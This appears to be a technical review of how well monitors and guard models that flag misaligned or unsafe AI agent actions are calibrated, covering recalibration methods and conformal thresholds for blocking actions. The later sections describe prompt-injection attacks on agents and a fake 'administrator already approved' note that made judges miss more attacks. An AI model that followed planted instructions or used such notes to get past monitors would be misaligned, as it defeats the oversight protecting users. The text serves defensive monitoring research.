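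In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of combining an agent's stated confidence across steps, using the last step, the mean and the minimum. They favour the minimum for judging how reliable a whole run was, reasoning that a run is only as reliable as its least reliable step. Across seven ways of running an agent, the minimum had the lowest ECE in six of seven comparisons on ALFWorld but only three of seven on WebShop. They didn't test the product, which Fang and colleagues used in their Multi-step method.

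A researcher who has labelled runs can fit the rule for combining confidence scores instead of choosing one. In the test with groups of four questions, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the mean, minimum, maximum, product and number of the scores. The regression's ECE was between 0.04 and 0.18, far lower than the product's, because it corrected the overconfidence in the individual answers.

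### Calibration at checkpoints

A score for the whole run is most useful while the run is still going on. *Trajectory-checkpoint ECE*, which Lin and colleagues propose, tests such scores as follows:

1. Fix the checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the scores, such as one after every step.
2. At each checkpoint that a run reaches, record the stated probability that the run will succeed.
3. When the run is over, pair each recorded probability with the final outcome.
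4. Sort the pairs from all checkpoints into bins and compute the ECE as usual.

This requires a label only for the outcome of each run. But step 4 pools early and late checkpoints, so their errors can cancel. Lin and colleagues therefore also report results for each checkpoint separately, with the signed error and the number of runs that reached it.

In their first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. The pooled ECE over 954 checkpoints was 0.125. The separate results show a clear trend:

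| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean stated probability | Share that succeeded | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The agent was underconfident at first and overconfident later, so its errors averaged only +0.01 when weighted by the number of runs. Recalibrating the scores on the pooled checkpoints lowered the pooled ECE to 0.028 but raised the error at step 6 from 0.320 to 0.414.

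The ECEs of the separate steps didn't show this trend. The largest was 2.3 times the pooled ECE, but the later groups are so small that the typical ratio was 2.2 even in simulations with perfectly calibrated scores. Lin and colleagues also excluded steps 5 and 6 from that calculation because each had fewer than 30 runs. The signed error needs fewer runs than a binned ECE, so it can be reported for those steps too.

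The same late overconfidence appeared with all four agents tested. "Early" in this table means steps 1–2 on HotpotQA and 1–10 on ALFWorld, and "late" means steps 4–6 and 41–50:

| Agent and task | Runs | Step limit | Success rate | Early error | Late error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 6 | 66% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 6 | 72% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
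| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 50 | 51% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 50 | 32% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. The ALFWorld agents also stated their confidence in each step, and those scores were too low. In the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B understated its chance of success by 0.31 for single steps and overstated it by 0.42 for the whole run. A developer who checked only the step scores would have concluded that the agent was underconfident.

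### A baseline that only counts steps

Lin and colleagues compared the model's stated confidence with a logistic regression whose only input is the number of steps the agent has taken. They fitted the regression on labelled runs but used the stated confidence without adjustment.

| Agent and task | Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.251 | **0.591** |
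| | Step count | **0.046** | **0.228** | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated confidence | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Step count | **0.021** | **0.168** | **0.755** |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated confidence | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Step count | **0.009** | **0.089** | **0.768** |

Counting steps works well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit. Runs of the easiest task type averaged 16 steps and 97% succeeded, while runs of the hardest type averaged 46 steps and 13.5% succeeded. On HotpotQA, the differences for Qwen2.5-32B were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini's runs there were so short that the step count had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step count did, but its ECE was more than 0.2 higher.

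Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration lowered its ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001, but only by making the scores nearly constant. The recalibrated Brier score was 0.098, the same as from always predicting the success rate.

A fair baseline can't use the total length of the run, which nobody knows until the run is over. On HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit. Giving the baseline the total length raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

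### The runs that remain

Each row of the HotpotQA table covers a different set of runs. Most of the successful runs had ended by step 4, so the 55 remaining were mainly difficult cases. A stated probability of 0.6 may be about right for all 300 runs but far too high for these 55. Estimates for late steps are also noisy. With 15 runs at step 6, the standard error of the success rate is about 0.09.

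The agent was underconfident at step 1 over all runs, but it appears overconfident in the first quarter when checkpoints are grouped by the fraction of the run completed. This is because only runs with at least four steps have a checkpoint in the first quarter, and these runs mostly fail. The first checkpoint of a three-step run is already a third of the way through.

When a detector can stop runs, the late checkpoints include only runs that it did not stop earlier. Lin and colleagues recommend turning off such interventions during the test or correcting for the selection.

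### Failed tasks and misaligned actions

These experiments measured whether agents completed their tasks and how well they predicted it. The coin example also applies to misalignment, since its mathematics holds for any yes-or-no outcome, and it may fit misalignment better than task completion. An agent can often repair a mistake and still complete the task, but if one misaligned action makes the whole run count as misaligned, no later step can change that.

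Suppose 1% of actions are misaligned and every run has twenty actions. Between 1% and 20% of runs then contain at least one misaligned action, depending on how the misaligned actions are distributed across runs. Multiplying probabilities as if the actions were independent gives 18%. But an agent that accepts a planted instruction will probably take several misaligned actions in the same run, so the true share may be well below 18%.

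The step-count results are less likely to carry over to misaligned actions, because they depend on failing agents using up their steps. An agent can leak a password in a short run that completes the task.

The ALFWorld runs also show that some mistakes can matter more than others. On average, Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about 35% of the way through a run and Llama-3.1-8B about 20%, with an average stated confidence in that step of 0.86 and 0.84 respectively. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. But at most one in ten succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent undoing the damage. A larger step limit might have let the agents finish some of these household tasks, but it wouldn't reverse a payment to the wrong person.

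### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) train a small model to predict whether a run succeeded, instead of combining step scores by a fixed rule. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), summarises the probabilities that the agent's language model gave to the tokens it wrote in 48 features. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within steps, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run and its steps were. A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success. The "reduced" version drops features that contribute little.

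Zhang, Xiong and Wu tested HTC on eight benchmarks. These are the ECEs for short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam:

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Token probabilities of the last step, recalibrated | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| HTC, reduced | **0.068** | **0.102** | **0.031** |

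HTC's AUROC was 0.752, 0.706 and 0.644 on these tests, so it ranked runs worst on the test where its ECE was lowest. Some of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam may come from learning how rarely the agent succeeds there. HTC's Brier score on that test was 0.090, which a constant forecast of 10% would match if 10% of runs succeeded.

HTC transfers well between some tasks and badly between others. A reduced model trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, lower than the 0.082 of one trained on HotpotQA itself, but the SimpleQA model's ECE on GPQA was 0.304. A model trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam.

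A model trained on seven of the benchmarks together had an ECE of 0.118 on the eighth, GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. A reduced model trained directly on GAIA had a higher ECE, 0.142, but did better on the Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647). A constant score of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, and neither model improved on that by much.

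Methods like HTC need to handle the last step carefully. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses HTC as a baseline but leaves out the final step if the agent only submits its work in it. The solution is already complete by then, so the token probabilities mainly reflect that the agent is ending the run.

A developer could train HTC on misalignment labels instead of success labels if the agent's token probabilities are available. But those probabilities measure how predictable the agent's words were to its own model, and an agent following a planted instruction may assign high probability to every token of a command to delete a file.

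## How well calibrated are current detectors, and does recalibration help?

Few studies measure calibration against labels of misaligned actions. Two that do, one by Fang and colleagues and one by Mohammadi, found large calibration errors for some detectors. Most results from 2026 come from two related problems, predicting whether an agent's task will succeed and judging whether a text is unsafe. These studies use similar models and prompts, so they give some idea of the errors to expect from a misalignment detector, although their labels mark failed tasks or harmful replies rather than misaligned actions.

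### Agents that review finished work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished patch, explored the code and stated the probability that the patch was correct. The benchmark's tests determined whether each patch was correct. In a variant, the second agent was told to look for bugs before giving a probability.

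| Model (share of tasks solved) | Prompt | Mean stated probability | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Standard | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | Find bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Standard | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | Find bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Standard | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | Find bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

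These ECEs compare the stated probability of success with the observed success rate. Using the probability of failure instead would give essentially the same values, so these ECEs follow the convention for misalignment probabilities rather than the convention for verdict confidence.

All six reviewers had worse Brier scores than they would have had by always stating the model's success rate, which would give 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models. Reading the patch didn't clearly help. With all three models, reviewers that saw only the task and the original code ranked the tasks slightly better than those that also saw the patch, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

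Asking the reviewer to find bugs lowered the ECE for every model. In one task, the standard reviewer gave a faulty one-line patch an 85% chance of success because it resembled existing code. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it found that another function would drop the new field from the output.

But a lower ECE doesn't show that reviewers found more bugs, because lowering every score would also reduce ECE when most patches fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the average score by 0.11 on correct patches and 0.12 on failed ones, so it hardly helped tell them apart. For Claude the drops were 0.08 and 0.16, and for Gemini 0.05 and 0.18. Claude and Gemini may have found more bugs, but with 100 tasks the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.09 and 0.18).

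Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates while the coding agents were still working. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The drop was similar in successful and failed runs. Claude was overconfident at the halfway point and underconfident at three quarters, but the ECE was about 0.2 at both.

### Training an agent to predict its outcome

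Hathidara trained the agent itself to state better probabilities of success at each step. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempted each ALFWorld task six times. Once the outcome was known, the reward for each step included 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This term is one minus the Brier score, so it is highest on average when the agent states the true probability. Hathidara tested four versions, which weighted the term differently or added terms to control how widely the probabilities spread.

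Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version. Hathidara warns that much of this drop comes from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Always predicting 0.057 would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

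The evidence of discrimination is better in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The Brier score fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with 0.161 for a constant prediction. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It didn't get detectably better at telling successful attempts at the same ALFWorld task from failed ones, though it did in the early steps of a second game environment, TextWorld.

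If training on misalignment labels worked the same way, a detector would learn which requests tend to lead to misaligned actions. That could help a developer decide which runs to supervise, but not tell which of two runs on the same request went wrong.

### Guard models that judge text

Guard models classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one called LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model can restore them if told that the text is safe, and again if told that it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods, *s*, becomes the probability that the text is unsafe:

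σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

This formula assumes that half of all texts are unsafe, so the score needs a base-rate correction anywhere else.

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of 13 guards, at 0.0875, compared with 0.0951 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard. The average is an unweighted mean over seven datasets, with values from 0.019 to 0.160, and LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of them. Lek and colleagues describe ECE as comparing confidence with accuracy, which is the verdict-confidence convention.

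Lek and colleagues also report the share of all texts that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. In their plot, LLaDA-Guard has few such errors and a low ECE. This measure is useful when software acts automatically on confident verdicts, but it doesn't measure calibration. A calibrated guard that always had a confidence of 0.95 would make such errors on 5% of texts, while a guard that never went above 0.90 would make none, however inaccurate it was.

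In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) predict whether a reply will become unsafe from only its beginning. For each beginning, they sampled 16 continuations, had a judge model classify each one, and used the unsafe share as the target. If 5 of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 0.31. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the probabilities that the model writing the reply gave to possible words.

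In tests on three text-generating models and three sets of 1,000 prompts, ProbGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) after ten tokens was between 0.007 and 0.099. According to the abstract, ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine combinations of model and prompt set, but another guard, ShieldHead, had a lower ECE in one of them (0.094 against 0.099).

These ECEs measure agreement with the judge model. On a labelled test, that judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe replies and missed 5.6% of unsafe ones. ProbGuard also had an advantage over the other guards because it was trained on this judge's verdicts. Its Brier scores aren't comparable with ordinary ones because they compare each forecast with the share of continuations that are unsafe, not with a single outcome. If 30% of continuations are unsafe, a forecast of 0.30 has a squared error of 0 against that share, but an average squared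 error of 0.21 against single outcomes.

Repeated sampling could also provide targets for agents. A researcher could restart a simulated run from the same step many times and count how often the agent goes on to do something misaligned. With 16 restarts, the standard error of that frequency can be as high as 0.125, and each restart requires simulating the rest of the run.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains separate models on public labelled data to estimate verdict confidence, the probability that a guard's verdict is correct. It is meant for companies that can't check the verdicts themselves because they can't inspect their users' texts. The paper uses three guards and 13 datasets, and tests each estimator on a dataset that it hadn't seen in training. Four of the datasets contain planted instructions of the kind that mislead agents, but the labels apply to the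 text, not to an agent's actions.

The average ECE was between 0.206 and 0.354, depending on the guard and the estimator. The scores were still useful for ranking, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.78. Using the best estimator for each guard, Faulkner and colleagues could keep the highest-scoring 38% to 52% of verdicts with an error rate of 15%, compared with 33% to 44% among all verdicts. They advise against reading the scores as estimates of a guard's accuracy in use.

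### Four ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses labelled examples to fit a rule that turns each raw score *c* into a corrected score. Two common methods work with the log odds, *z* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). The table shows the results of four methods on the 100-action example, where 2 of the 80 actions that scored 0.10 are misaligned, as are 12 of the 20 that scored 0.90.

| Method | Corrected score | 0.10 becomes | 0.90 becomes |
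|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(*z*/*T*) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Platt scaling | σ(*az* + *b*) | 0.025 | 0.60 |
| Histogram binning | *f*ₘ, the misaligned share in the score's bin | 0.025 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic regression | the best-fitting rule that never decreases | 0.025 | 0.60 |

Temperature scaling fits one number, *T*, which the developer chooses to minimize log loss. A *T* above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves them away from it. Guo and colleagues recommend this method for neural networks, but it changes nothing in the example, where the best *T* is exactly 1 because 90 of the 100 verdicts are right and the verdict confidence is already 0.90. Temperature scaling can't lower both scores at once, so the ECE of the misalignment probabilities stays at 0.12.

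Platt scaling adds a shift, *b*, which can lower every score. Fitting Platt scaling to the example gives *a* = 0.93 and *b* = −1.63. A score of 0.90 has log odds of 2.20, so the corrected log odds are 0.93 × 2.20 − 1.63 ≈ 0.41, which is a probability of 0.60. The same calculation turns 0.10 into 0.025. The fit is perfect only because the example has two distinct scores and there are two numbers to adjust, *a* and *b*.

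Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency of misaligned actions in its bin. Isotonic regression is similar, but it chooses the bins from the data so that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. Suppose three equally large bins with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have frequencies of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges those bins and gives both a score of 0.25.

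Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log odds, so a developer whose detector reports vote shares has to move such scores slightly toward 0.5 before using temperature or Platt scaling, or choose one of the other two methods.

### What recalibration can't fix

Recalibration can't improve AUROC if it applies a strictly increasing function to the scores. Temperature scaling always does this, and Platt scaling does if its slope *a* is positive. If *a* is negative, Platt scaling reverses the order of the scores, which improves AUROC only for a detector that ranks worse than chance. Histogram binning isn't strictly increasing, because it can reverse the order of two bins.

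A recalibration rule fitted on one task can make calibration worse on another. Suppose we run the detector from the example on a second task, and it again gives 80 actions a score of 0.10 and 20 a score of 0.90. This time, 20% of the first group and 95% of the second group are misaligned. The raw scores have an ECE of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. The corrected scores of 0.025 and 0.60 have an ECE of 0.8 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.21.

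If the base rate alone had changed, the developer could keep *a* and adjust *b*, since the base-rate correction adds the same amount to every score's log odds. When the detector also makes different errors on the new task, the developer needs new labels. Faulkner and colleagues fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on their training datasets and applied them to unseen datasets. The results would have directly tested how well recalibration transfers, but the paper reports only the uncorrected ECEs.

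The size of the labelled set limits how well a developer can recalibrate a detector. Suppose there are 50 labelled actions, as in the development set of Fang and colleagues, and 5 are misaligned. If the detector gave every action the same score, the developer would have only one frequency to estimate, but its 95% interval would still run from about 0.04 to 0.22. With 1,000 labelled actions and the same base rate, the interval would be 0.08 to 0.12.

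Fifty labelled actions may be enough to show that scores are far too high and to fit a single shift, but histogram binning with ten bins would leave only about five actions in each bin, which is too few. Platt scaling is safer with few labels because it fits only two numbers, but it can't correct an error that changes direction several times along the scale.

The developer also has to test the recalibrated scores on runs that weren't used to fit the rule. Histogram binning always gets an ECE of 0 on the data used to fit it if the test uses the same bins. When labels are few, cross-validation makes better use of them. The developer splits the runs into groups, fits the rule on all but one group, corrects the scores in the remaining group, and repeats this for each group.

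### Comparing detectors before or after recalibration

Raw scores are the fairer comparison for users who will run a detector on new tasks without labels. But if users can recalibrate, a difference in raw ECE may not matter. For example, Kaddour and colleagues found that with GPT-5.2-Codex, a prompt asking for bugs was better calibrated than the standard prompt before recalibration, with an ECE of 0.30 against 0.42. After Platt scaling, the standard prompt's ECE was 0.01. It also ranked patches about as well as the bug-finding prompt and cost $0.23 per patch instead of $0.52.

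The ECE of 0.01 is doubtful, because even a calibrated reviewer would usually get a higher ECE on 100 new tasks by chance. Kaddour and colleagues may have fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks. But the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's scores almost equally on good and bad patches, which a developer can also do with a formula. For Claude, the bug-finding prompt's higher AUROC would remain after recalibration, if it is real.

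Recalibration could also change the ranking of text guards. Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with other guards as released, and Qwen3Guard had a higher average PR-AUC than LLaDA-Guard (0.941 against 0.927). If both were recalibrated on the same labelled data, Qwen3Guard might have the better Brier score.

A study can serve both users who recalibrate detectors and users who don't by reporting each detector's Brier score on an unseen task before and after recalibration, with the same recalibration method and labels for every detector. The number of labels should be realistic for users, because a detector that needs 5,000 labelled actions to become useful is a poor choice for a team that has 50.

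### Choosing a threshold that limits misses

Software that only has to block or allow an action doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes how to choose a threshold that keeps the chance of missing a misaligned action below a limit δ:

1. Collect *n* actions that are known to be misaligned, and score them with the detector.
2. For each possible threshold, count the *k* misaligned actions that score below it.
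3. Use the highest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ δ.

This is the standard rule in conformal risk control. If the next misaligned action comes from the same source as the *n* known ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1. The rule adds 1 to the number of misses in case the new action is also missed. With 99 misaligned actions and a limit of 10%, the threshold can miss at most 9 of them.

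The method uses only the order of the scores, so recalibrating a badly calibrated detector doesn't change the result if the ranking stays the same. The limit covers only misaligned actions, so it doesn't depend on the base rate, but it also doesn't restrict how many aligned actions the software will block. If even the threshold that misses none of the known examples fails the condition in step 3, the only safe choice is to block everything.

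In Ray's test, all 23 judge models had to block everything under a limit of 5%. The test used 97 user instructions and 35 attacker goals from the agent benchmark AgentDojo. The judges received only these short texts and no tool calls, so the test didn't cover misaligned actions.

The test's small size is enough to explain this result. Ray split the data in half, which left 17 or 18 attacks for choosing the threshold. Even a perfect judge would have failed, because with 18 attacks and no misses the rule gives 1/19 = 5.3%, which is above the 5% limit. Meeting that limit requires at least 19 attacks.

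Looser limits allowed some instructions through. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. With a limit of 20%, it missed about 14% of attacks, though the uncertainty range extended up to 26%. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 and didn't rise steadily with model size.

Detectors need many more calibration examples for long runs. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-step run below 5%, the simplest approach is to limit the chance of a miss at each step to 0.25%, which requires at least 399 misaligned actions. Ray shows that a developer can avoid dividing the 5% among steps by calibrating on whole runs, provided that those runs are representative of the ones in use.

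The guarantee also assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent tries next. Ray tested this with an agent under attack, in 949 runs without a detector and 949 with each of two detectors that could block its calls:

| Detector | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

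The smaller model prevented more attacks only because it blocked most calls. Ray also tested the models on pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher score in about 97% of pairs, compared with 56% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

Blocking also caused some attacks. In 389 tasks that Ray ran both with and without a detector, the larger model prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was active. A threshold chosen from recorded runs can't account for these changes, so a developer has to test the detector while it is blocking actions.

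The limit also doesn't hold against attackers who change what the detector reads. Ray added a short note to the 35 attack goals claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the note raised the share of missed attacks by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.
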